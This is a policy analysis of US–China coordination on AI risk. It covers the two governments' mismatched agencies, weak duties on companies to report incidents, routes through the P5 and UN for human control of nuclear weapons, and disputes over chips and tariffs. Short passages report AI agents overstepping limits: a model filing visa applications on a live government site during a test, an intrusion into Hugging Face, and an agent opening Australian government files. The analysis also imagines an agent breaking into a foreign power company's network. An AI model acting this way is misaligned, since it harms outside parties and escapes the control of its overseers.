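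CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and Arvind Raman, a Commerce official, took over as acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would work for Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The move would bring some of the experts closer to decision-makers but leave fewer at the centre.

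Kratsios's office has mostly promoted AI, and Cairncross's office mostly defends computer networks. The National Security Agency (NSA) has strong technical staff and helps decide which models the government examines before release. The Energy Department's laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Bessent, Vice-President JD Vance and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, so its report is due in February 2027, though the president could extend its work or hand its functions to an agency. The US may therefore not settle who is responsible for what until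 February.

The Pentagon's AI office is now the Super Intelligence Office, and its head reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). Michael is also a vice-chair of the Force, which put him in charge of designing how AI companies report incidents to the government (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The official responsible for getting better AI to the American military will therefore help decide what civilian officials know about AI incidents when they write to Beijing.

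### The Chinese side

In China, the lead on the AI dialogue seems to have moved from the foreign ministry to the commerce ministry. The foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue after the May summit, while Washington issued no matching statement. On 24 September the commerce ministry announced that the first session had already taken place as part of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

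The foreign ministry still speaks for China on global AI governance. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that on 28 September the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was ready to continue exchanges through the dialogue and wanted the UN to have a central role. Sun Xiaobo heads the ministry's arms control department, serves as its coordinator for AI affairs, and has co-chaired a dialogue on AI with Britain. But the ministry has few technical staff, lacks the rank to direct the agencies that manage AI at home, and relies on outside scholars, particularly at Tsinghua University.

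According to the Asia Society, the main domestic powers are divided like this:

- **The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)** regulates algorithms and online content, and clears AI services before public release. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department.
- **The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology** handles industrial policy and technical standards.
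- **The Ministry of Science and Technology** funds research and has sent a vice-minister to international meetings on AI safety.
- **The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC)**, the state planning body, steers investment and data-centre construction.
- **The Ministry of Public Security** enforces network security rules, and **the Ministry of State Security** handles intelligence.
- **The People's Liberation Army (PLA)** follows commercial AI through its own units, which report up a separate military chain.

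The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), unveiled in February 2025, is a network of institutes rather than a government agency, so it matches CAISI less closely than it appears to. It doesn't test models itself, but some members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on a US export blacklist since 2025, so American officials would find it awkward to work with.

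| Task | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Treasury leads; the State Department has the experience | He Lifeng and the commerce ministry lead; the foreign ministry speaks on global AI governance | The leaders match in rank, but both specialise in trade |
| Testing | CAISSI; the NSA and Energy Department laboratories for secret work | The Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes; CAC for checks before release | CAISSI is a government centre, while the best Chinese testers work at institutes with no power to negotiate |
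| Incident response | The cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and, for now, the Super Intelligence Force | CAC, the national computer emergency team, the police | Neither side has named an office to send and receive notices |
| Military matters | The Pentagon | The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs | Neither Bessent nor He can give orders to the armed forces |

### How a mismatch stops a measure

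The first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, had a similar problem. White House staff and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese one. The Asia Society argues that the channel did not survive the change of administration because diplomats and generalists ran it without institutions that understood advanced models and had authority over them. That can't be the whole explanation, since the two governments never held a second meeting, even though Biden stayed in office for eight months after Geneva.

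The present arrangement could delay an urgent notice. Suppose CAISSI learns that an American company's agent has entered the network of a Chinese power company. CAISSI's agreement with the American company is voluntary, so it can ask for the logs but cannot demand them. It would probably need the Treasury's approval to contact Beijing, and the NSA would want to remove anything secret. If the message then went to He's trade officials, they would have to find someone who could understand it. That might be CAC, but the police enforce network security at companies, and if the power company also supplied a military base, only the PLA could say what had happened there. Even if all these officials did their jobs properly, the reply could take two days.

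In an exchange on testing, limited authority would be a bigger problem than speed. CAISSI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could probably agree on test settings within weeks, but the laboratory could not compel a Chinese company to hand over an unreleased model or oblige a regulator to act on the result. On the American side, the June executive order keeps secret the benchmark used to decide which models need government review. CAISSI's staff might therefore be unable to tell Chinese testers what score makes a model dangerous, even if they know it.

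The gap is widest on military matters. Bessent announced the November understanding on military AI, but the Pentagon writes the rules for American weapons. Xi can direct the PLA himself, but officers would still have to turn his general words into specific orders. Udinmwen notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Treasury and China's commerce ministry would be poorly suited to working that out.

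### Would either government know what to report?

Even well-matched offices can pass on only what companies tell them. In an October 2026 article, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin argue that leading AI companies in both countries do not currently supply the information a notice would need. Lizzi Lee works at the Asia Society centre that published the analysis of the two bureaucracies, so the article is not fully independent of that analysis.

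#### The missing American duty

No federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Lee and Hedlin. Two bills that might change this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. A 2022 law provides for reports of serious cyber incidents from the critical infrastructure operators that suffer them, but not from a developer whose AI agent caused them.

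The administration's October response to an AI incident supports Lee and Hedlin. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, during a test, had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website between May and August. The Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the Force is not a regulator. On 17 October, Clayton cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), which suggests that companies had no legal duty to report. The incident-response practices that three federal agencies published that month are voluntary. The White House accord sets no deadline for reporting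 incidents and doesn't require companies to tell a regulator about them.

Some states go further, though not far enough for this purpose. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the law counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion under that clause. California officials may pass reports to the federal government but do not have to. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

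Washington also has little money for checking what companies report. According to Lee and Hedlin, CAISSI's annual budget is $15 million and the UK's AI Security Institute's is almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. The institute's own figure of roughly £66 million a year is consistent with theirs. The comparison understates the American effort, because the NSA and the Energy Department also test models on separate budgets. Still, CAISSI has only about $250,000 for each of the 59 American models, and CAISSI also has to assess foreign ones.

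#### China's divided supervision

Chinese regulators have much more power over companies than their US counterparts. CAC has recently required tests, traceable models, controls on model behaviour and safeguards against loss of control, according to Lee and Hedlin. Officials from CAC and the NDRC have also visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But China has no specialised central body like CAISSI, and several agencies share supervision.

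Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report sufficiently serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one, a rule Lee and Hedlin do not mention. If an American agent broke into a Chinese company and the company noticed, Beijing would probably hear about it quickly. The rule seems less useful if a Chinese company's agent breaks into a foreign network and does no harm in China.

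Existing rules in both countries mostly cover the victim of an intrusion, but a useful notice has to come from the side that caused it. Lee and Hedlin want Washington to publish its testing framework, make it binding, and have an industry body or public agency choose and pay outside auditors. In China, they want CAC to define what companies must report and technical institutes to develop the tests. They also recommend a scheme from the Chinese company Z.ai and Concordia AI that sorts models by whether they are safe to publish in full, need a staged release, or should be held back by developers for review.

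Officials could begin with a simpler step, getting a contact at each AI developer who answers at night. CAISI already has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and could ask each of them for one. CAC could order Chinese developers to provide one. American companies could still refuse to share details, but officials would know whom to ask.

### Capacity or trust?

The Asia Society analysis attributes much of the difficulty to an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who can test a model are mostly not the people with the power to regulate or negotiate. After the two presidents endorse cooperation, someone has to define which test results are dangerous, get several agencies to agree, and approve the next step. Without an office that can do all this, the endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process", in which officials meet and exchange views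 but nothing follows. In Washington, many of those officials also leave when the administration changes.

The paper doesn't claim that capacity explains everything, and it calls mistrust fundamental. The two explanations are hard to separate because they often predict the same thing. For example, Biden and Xi were able to agree on human control over nuclear weapons. That agreement didn't involve any testing agency, which fits the capacity explanation, and didn't require either side to reveal anything to the other, which fits the mistrust explanation equally well.

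Two cases point more clearly to limited US capacity. The United States stayed out of a joint testing exercise with its allies in July 2025, although it trusts them far more than it trusts China. The visa applications did not involve China either. An American company's model had been filing forms with a US department for months before the public learned of it, and the government still had no settled process for such reports.

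Other failures seem to have come from distrust, or at least politics, and better agencies would not have prevented them. The hotline calls of 1999 and 2001 went unanswered although someone in Beijing only had to pick up, and China suspended the maritime safety talks in 2022 although they had an established format. The problem may also be partly that China's aims are unclear. A commentary from CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, says that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue. Even a Chinese agency with plenty of experts and authority would need to know what the country's leaders wanted from the talks.

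The slow start since September probably has more to do with capacity than with trust, because both governments have endorsed a channel but neither has named an office to run it. Trust will matter more after the first serious dispute, when officials in Beijing or Washington have to decide whether to keep responding through the channel.

The quickest way to give American testers more authority is to bring them closer to the NSA and the White House, as the administration is doing. But that would reinforce the view in Beijing, which the Asia Society describes, that American AI laboratories are becoming part of the national security state. Chinese researchers say they can't assess a model properly without access to it, and officials in Washington can easily take that as an attempt to get American technology. Giving CAISI more money and its own legal mandate would be safer, but it would take longer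 and require Congress to act.

### Which offices should be paired?

The simplest choice would be to leave everything with Bessent and He. Both have access to their presidents, and He has influence inside the NDRC. But the American role depends heavily on Bessent, and his successor at the Treasury might not want it. A tariff dispute could also interrupt messages about AI. The negotiators kept the subjects partly separate in September, when US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. But China's commerce ministry counted the AI agreement among the results of the trade round.

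Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could lead with CAISSI's support, with the foreign ministry and CAC as their Chinese counterparts. Their model is the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a State Department official as director and a senior military officer as deputy. In an AI version, the deputy would come from CAISSI. The State Department already knows how to run such a centre, but this arrangement would add a step on each side, because diplomats would receive messages that only the testers or regulators fully understand. The foreign ministry also has no power to make CAC or the police answer quickly.

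Their other option is for CAC to lead on the Chinese side. Notices would reach specialists immediately, and serious ones could go quickly to the top, since Cai Qi, who is effectively Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above CAC. But American officials would be reporting their companies' failures to an agency whose head also helps run party propaganda, and some would refuse or leave out useful details. CAC also has powers over companies that no American agency has, so Beijing might expect answers that the State Department could not obtain. CAC is a party organ under one name and a state body under another, and Karson and Koh advise using the state name. That would make the arrangement easier to defend in Washington, although the staff would be the same.

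Godek and Elmgren would give each specialist subgroup its own lead agencies, under a coordinating group, so that the arrangement doesn't rely on a single pair of agencies. This suits regular meetings better than an emergency, when someone has to know which of several offices to call.

For urgent notices, the best compromise is probably to keep the State Department and the foreign ministry as the official points of contact but place a CAISI engineer at the American desk and a CAC engineer at the Chinese one. Bessent and He could remain in charge of the wider dialogue and settle disputes between agencies. A military officer could join the American desk fairly easily, as in the nuclear centre. Adding one to the Chinese desk would be harder because the PLA has its own chain of command, and a civilian ministry could not simply ask for an officer.

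## Should these steps be taken to the five nuclear powers and the United Nations?

The United States and China could run an incident channel by themselves if they had well-matched offices, but they are not the only countries that could start a nuclear war. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao proposes that the two encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the human-control principle, under which humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two could then take the principle to the United Nations. The obvious place to ask the other three is the P5 process, whose members have not agreed on a joint statement since January 2022.

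### What the P5 process does

The P5 are the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. They are the permanent members of the UN Security Council and the only countries that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Their officials have consulted on nuclear matters since a conference in London in September 2009, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament* (2026).

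The five nuclear powers' group has a rotating chair and acts only by consensus. In the British chapter of Dall'Arche, Doyle and colleagues' *European and P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Sahil Shah calls it a consultative forum that was never meant for negotiations. Officials present their governments' nuclear doctrines, compare views on what could cause a war, and keep most of the discussion confidential.

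The early meetings produced some modest results. In 2012 the United States gave the other four a tour of its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. China led work on a shared glossary of nuclear terms, which the five published in 2015. The group issued joint positions regularly until 2016. In January 2022 the five leaders declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. Shah writes that the Western members then refused to carry on as usual with Moscow, and that Britain has been cautious about widening the agenda or sending more senior officials. The meetings continued, chaired by Russia in Riyadh and Geneva in 2024, by China in Dubai that December, and twice by Britain after it took the chair in September 2025. France was due to take over in the summer of 2026, according to the center's *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, so it presumably has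 the chair now.

Besides the war, another obstacle is that Russia and, to a lesser extent, China have resisted any new measures to reduce risk. Thomas Countryman, a former American arms control official who wrote the US chapter, adds that Beijing resists security talks with Washington and presents its participation in the P5 as an adequate substitute. At a congressional hearing in March 2026, the State Department's Thomas DiNanno was asked whether the administration had sought direct talks with Russia or China. He said only that it planned to engage through the P5. Washington and Beijing are therefore both referring their most difficult issues to the P5, which can't negotiate.

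The five also failed to save the NPT's review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Negotiators repeatedly weakened the text, and by the last day they had dropped a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, their last treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, which expired in February. The conference's president still did not put the text to a vote, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). This was the third review conference in a row to fail. Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, but this time the five were divided among themselves, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

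### Where each of the five stands

Shah wanted Britain to use its chairmanship of the five nuclear powers' group to put AI on the agenda. Under this proposal, each delegation would bring technologists, a working group might study how AI changes a crisis, and the five would develop minimum standards, including human control over the relevant systems. The group is not known to have agreed to any of this, but its agenda is flexible. A Russian diplomat told Sputnik (*Five Nuclear Powers May Hold Expert Meeting in NYC*, 2026) that the five settle the content of such meetings immediately beforehand. A determined chair could therefore add AI at short notice, though any member could remove it as quickly.

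| Country | Closest public commitment to human control | Vote on the UN's nuclear AI resolution, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The pledge of 2022; Biden's statement with Xi in 2024 | Against |
| Britain | The pledge of 2022 | Against |
| France | The pledge of 2022 | Against |
| China | Xi's statement with Biden in 2024 | Abstained |
| Russia | No pledge known; its doctrine leaves the decision to the president | Against |

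Four of the five nuclear powers have accepted the principle in some form, which leaves Russia to persuade. A narrow version should require little of Moscow. Russia's published nuclear doctrine already gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Vladimir Putin could affirm the principle by restating his own powers.

A broader version would affect systems Russia values. In 2011 the commander of its missile forces said that Perimeter, the Soviet-built retaliation system, was still on duty. Russia has also been developing Poseidon, a crewless nuclear-armed torpedo that would have to cross an ocean largely on its own. Russian officers would not want to explain to Americans what role humans play in either system. Politics may matter more than the weapons, because Russia would be accepting a principle that the United States, Britain and France announced first, while all three support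 Ukraine. Russia would probably want something in return for accepting it.

### How the countries voted at the United Nations

The vote in the table was on a resolution that Mexico proposed. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the UnitedNations, the Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. North Korea and Israel also voted against it. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, writes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine that opposed it, so it must have abstained.

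The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution even though it was close to their own pledge. They may have disliked the passages about eliminating nuclear weapons altogether, or the idea of the Assembly supervising their command systems. A country's vote on this resolution, including Russia's, is a poor guide to whether it accepts human control. The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

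India, which has nuclear weapons but has never joined the NPT, went further in October 2026. Its delegate told the Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable*. Biden and Xi said almost exactly the same thing in Lima. India is not part of the P5 process, so a five-power declaration would leave out a country that already agrees with it.

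A second resolution, on military AI in general, had much wider support. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the disarmament committee approved it by 166 to 5, with five abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier under Biden, but this time it told the committee that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

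The second resolution set up only a three-day exchange of views, held in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says it was to write a factual summary for the Assembly. It is hard to see how this kind of meeting could control anybody, so the American objection must be to where such meetings might lead.

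Washington took the same position in November. The day after Bessent announced the understanding with Xi on military AI, a UN conference in Geneva ended with a weak promise to keep discussing rules on autonomous weapons for up to two more years. About 100 countries had backed regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The administration seems willing to discuss human control with Xi, as long as this does not produce a rule that others can apply to American weapons.

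### The three-power declaration of November 2026

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first time the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers had met as a group. They issued a joint text, which Trump and Xi have not managed to do on AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has only four points. The first three concern UN reform, the supply of refined petroleum and limits on the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

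The published declaration does not mention AI, although Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit* says that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on it. The declaration does not specify when or where the nuclear dialogue will begin, or which officials will attend.

The short text went further than some people thought possible. In March, Countryman had doubted that the P5 could even repeat the sentence about nuclear war, because each member would insist on adding explanations. Three of the five have now repeated it without adding any, which suggests that leaders who want such a statement can agree on one more easily than officials can.

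#### Could the dialogue take up human control?

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* proposes modest first steps for the three powers, such as notifying each other before missile launches and setting up a Chinese risk reduction centre like those in Washington and Moscow. Agreeing on the human-control principle, which the paper does not suggest, would arguably be easier than either step, because it would take only one sentence and, of the three, only Russia has yet to accept it.

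China's usual objections to three-way arms control also apply less here. Since 2019 Beijing has refused such talks, saying that its arsenal is much smaller and that the United States and Russia should cut theirs first. A sentence about who decides on a launch does not limit any country's arsenal. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises.

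China may still attach a condition. It normally responds to proposals on nuclear risk by calling for an agreement among the nuclear powers not to use the weapons first, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) explains. If Beijing insisted on negotiating that agreement together with these steps, Washington would refuse. The dialogue may also stop before then. American and Chinese officials held arms control consultations in November 2023, and China later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan.

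No public evidence shows whether anybody proposed the principle in Shenzhen. If one of the three rejected it there, its prospects are poor. If the drafters, who had little time and wanted a short text, did not think of it, somebody could propose it at the first meeting.

#### Leaving out Britain and France

Britain and France would lose little from a three-power statement on human control, because they promised more in 2022. But the three largest powers could settle on wording that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and treat it as the standard. British and French officials might then struggle to keep warning systems under discussion.

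The United States, China and Russia could also lose something by leaving out Britain and France. Russian officials have insisted that multilateral arms control talks include both countries, so Moscow could use their absence as a reason to delay. The European Council on Foreign Relations thinks that their participation in measures to reduce risk would require little and might make China more willing to join. Britain and France have preferred to keep such talks within the P5. They also fear that Trump will give Putin concessions on Ukraine in exchange for progress on arms control, which gives them reason both to avoid the talks and to want to take part.

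A sensible compromise would be for the three to agree on a sentence and then bring it to the P5, where Britain and France could endorse it and restate their own broader version. The declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won took a similar route. Reagan and Gorbachev first made it in 1985, Biden and Putin repeated it in June 2021, and the P5 adopted it less than seven months later. Russia's invasion of Ukraine soon afterward shows that such a sentence does little to restrain a government that has decided on war.

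### Other international bodies

#### The summits on responsible military AI

The REAIM summits, held outside the UN, have covered military AI since 2023. At the first, in The Hague, both the United States and China endorsed the call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the closing document but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, neither did, and only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. Having lost the support of both governments, REAIM is not a promising place to launch a principle they share, though it could spread one they had already adopted.

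#### The UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, and a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. Both deal only with non-military AI, so neither can take up nuclear command. They would be better suited to loss of control and testing. For example, Beijing would probably find a definition of loss of control easier to accept from a UN panel than from CAISI.

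The United States would find this harder because it opposed the panel's appointment, and positions have hardened since. According to CNews, a Russian technology site, the American representative rejected global management of AI at a Security Council meeting in September 2026, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly. On 25 November a UN committee approved a Russian draft on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The United States and the European Union objected. Russia and its co-sponsors wanted developing countries to have wider access to AI and warned against a few states and companies monopolising it. Many governments like that message, but a text passed over American objections will not change what American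 laboratories do.

#### The Biological Weapons Convention

A joint statement on AI and biological weapons would be easier to take to other countries, because nearly all of them already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. If Washington and Beijing agreed that the Convention's ban covers weapon designs that exist only as data, they could submit that interpretation as a joint paper to its working group. They could then ask the next review conference, due by the end of 2027, to include it in the final declaration.

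Members decide by consensus, so any of them could block the proposal. If Russia did, the United States and China would still have their own statement, and other countries could endorse it one by one. Starting talks among all the members without a joint US–China paper seems worse, since the working group has struggled for years to finish its existing work.

### Two countries first, or everyone first?

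Most proposals follow Sun's order, starting with the United States and China, then adding the other three nuclear powers in the P5, and then the rest of the United Nations. The main reasons are speed and secrecy. Even with only Washington to negotiate with, Beijing took months to accept one sentence in 2024, and nearly 200 countries met in New York for four weeks without reaching an agreement. Officials also can't discuss weaknesses in nuclear command in front of the General Assembly. Even the P5, which meets confidentially, has trouble getting past prepared presentations.

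The opposite order starts at the UN, where the majority sets out a rule and so puts pressure on the nuclear powers to accept it. Its supporters can reasonably argue that a nuclear war would kill people in countries that had no part in a deal between Washington and Beijing. China officially sympathises, as it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and developing countries included, and Sun denies wanting a "G2" in which two powers run the field. Beijing may also find it easier to follow a proposal from Mexico than one from Washington.

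The record since 2025 does not favour starting at the UN, at least for nuclear weapons. The General Assembly has already stated the rule, with 118 votes in favour, but four of the P5 voted against it. China abstained despite its support for the UN, and Mexico's authorship may have helped to secure even that. China evidently prefers to discuss nuclear questions in smaller groups. The Trump administration dislikes UN oversight of AI so much that a proposal may do worse in Washington if it comes from the UN.

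The United States and China should probably go first on human control, and Trump would have to make the first move. American diplomats can hardly press Putin to adopt a principle that their own president has not repeated. If Trump and Xi reaffirmed it, they could approach Russia through the three-power dialogue and Britain and France through the P5. The UN would come last, with a resolution that welcomes what the five have done and invites India and the other nuclear-armed states to join. Governments that voted against a demand in 2025 might well vote for such a resolution. It would let China point to the UN's role without requiring the United States to accept supervision.

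The incident channel is different because it may never need to become a single worldwide system. After Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, France and Britain set up separate lines to Moscow within about four years. An OpenAI agent opened Australian government files in June, and countries in Australia's position could likewise ask Washington or Beijing for their own arrangements. They would have good reason to resent a channel that carried warnings only to the two countries whose companies build most of the agents.

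## What could block these agreements or leave them empty?

Either the United States or China could drop an arrangement over a dispute unrelated to AI risk, and other countries can join only if both maintain it. The two governments could also keep meeting without agreeing on the purpose of the meetings, or exchange promises that neither can verify.

### Chips, tariffs and Taiwan

Diplomats call it linkage when a government makes progress on one issue depend on progress on another. For example, China could refuse to answer incident notices until the United States sold it better chips.

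Some evidence supports this worry. Chris McGuire, who led policy on China and AI at Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Chinese diplomats at the Geneva talks of May 2024 complained about export controls while American experts outlined shared risks. The Brookings article by Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander similarly describes a meeting that drifted into politics and trade. Both accounts are American. China has also stopped talks on one subject because of a dispute over another. In 2022, it suspended the maritime safety talks and broke off climate talks over Taiwan.

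#### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States had already banned sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computers containing those chips in other countries. On 16 November, as Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department acted to close this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of such chips.

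China's commerce ministry protested the next day. It said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). In the reported statement, the ministry did not threaten the AI talks, even though it helps to lead them. The rule took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). That day Xi met Trump and asked him to work with China on AI risks. Beijing's readout did not mention the chip restrictions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). UDN reported that the two sides had also confirmed the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November. It is not known whether that session took place.

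So a new chip rule did not make Beijing drop AI from a meeting of the two leaders. Earlier, in October 2023, the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, and four weeks later Biden and Xi still agreed to hold the AI talks that took place in Geneva. So far, Beijing seems to treat chip controls as something to complain about, but not as a reason to refuse to discuss AI risk.

It was a fairly easy test, though. Xi was hosting the APEC summit and would have embarrassed himself by refusing to see his most important guest. He may also have expected a measure like this, because Trump often threatens or takes punitive technology measures before these meetings, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule had not yet done much damage either. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so some of those companies may not lose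 computing power until mid-February 2027. And Xi conceded nothing by repeating that humans should control AI. A harder test would be whether a Chinese official answers an incident notice in the week that a large Chinese developer loses its rented chips.

Relations have worsened since. In late November the administration announced plans for 20 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods, a level China had accepted, but warned that it could double them if trade talks collapsed. On 30 November China imposed export controls on advanced robots, and hours later Washington published a warning about the risks of doing business in China, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. In reply, China's commerce ministry again criticised the chip rule. It also objected to US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, according to Global Times' *China firmly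 opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

According to UDN, officials prepared even the AI dialogue's November session within the trade talks, so tariffs may threaten the dialogue more than chips do. The events of November also did not test whether the dialogue would survive a dispute over Taiwan. China suspended security talks over Taiwan in both 2022 and 2024, and a large American arms sale could lead it to suspend the AI dialogue too.

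#### Deliberate linkage

Some Americans want to use linkage deliberately. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development that leaves China permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get one. A threat might help secure a slowdown, which requires each side to give up something valuable. It makes little sense for an incident channel, because Washington would be threatening to suspend a channel that also protects the United States.

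Linkage can also work the other way, with Washington holding back export controls to protect relations with China. Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed some chip restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). If he did, members of Congress who want tougher controls could conclude that the talks are the obstacle.

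The usual answer is to keep chips off the agenda. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all recommend this, though they disagree about much else. Sheehan (2026) does too in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, adding that a country will not do serious safety work as a half-hearted concession to a rival. He writes that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety for chips. Even if both governments agree to keep chips off the agenda, either can still cancel the meeting.

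### Limits on AI, or only an exchange of methods?

McGuire thinks a worthwhile agreement would probably limit China's AI development, and that China will not accept such limits yet. He agrees that the two countries share an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists and will eventually have to cooperate. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling behind. He estimates that China is about eight months behind, and thinks it believes it can catch up and sees safety talks as a way to get technology. He adds that Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. Chinese leaders also have no memory of anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which preceded the first effective US–Soviet agreements.

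McGuire proposes "maximum pressure". He argues that tighter export controls would widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months, and that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want negotiations that put even modest limits on it. China would comply with an agreement because superior American models might detect violations. In the meantime, McGuire would accept a dialogue confined to safety, but he did not want Trump to seek an agreement in Beijing in May.

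Brookings presents McGuire's position as a plan for "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Both phrases are his, but he is more cautious than they suggest. He used the first when explaining why the 2024 nuclear statement is a poor model for harder agreements, and the second when predicting what a worried Beijing might want. He isn't proposing to limit American AI now, but he does want an effective agreement eventually, so the disagreement is still real.

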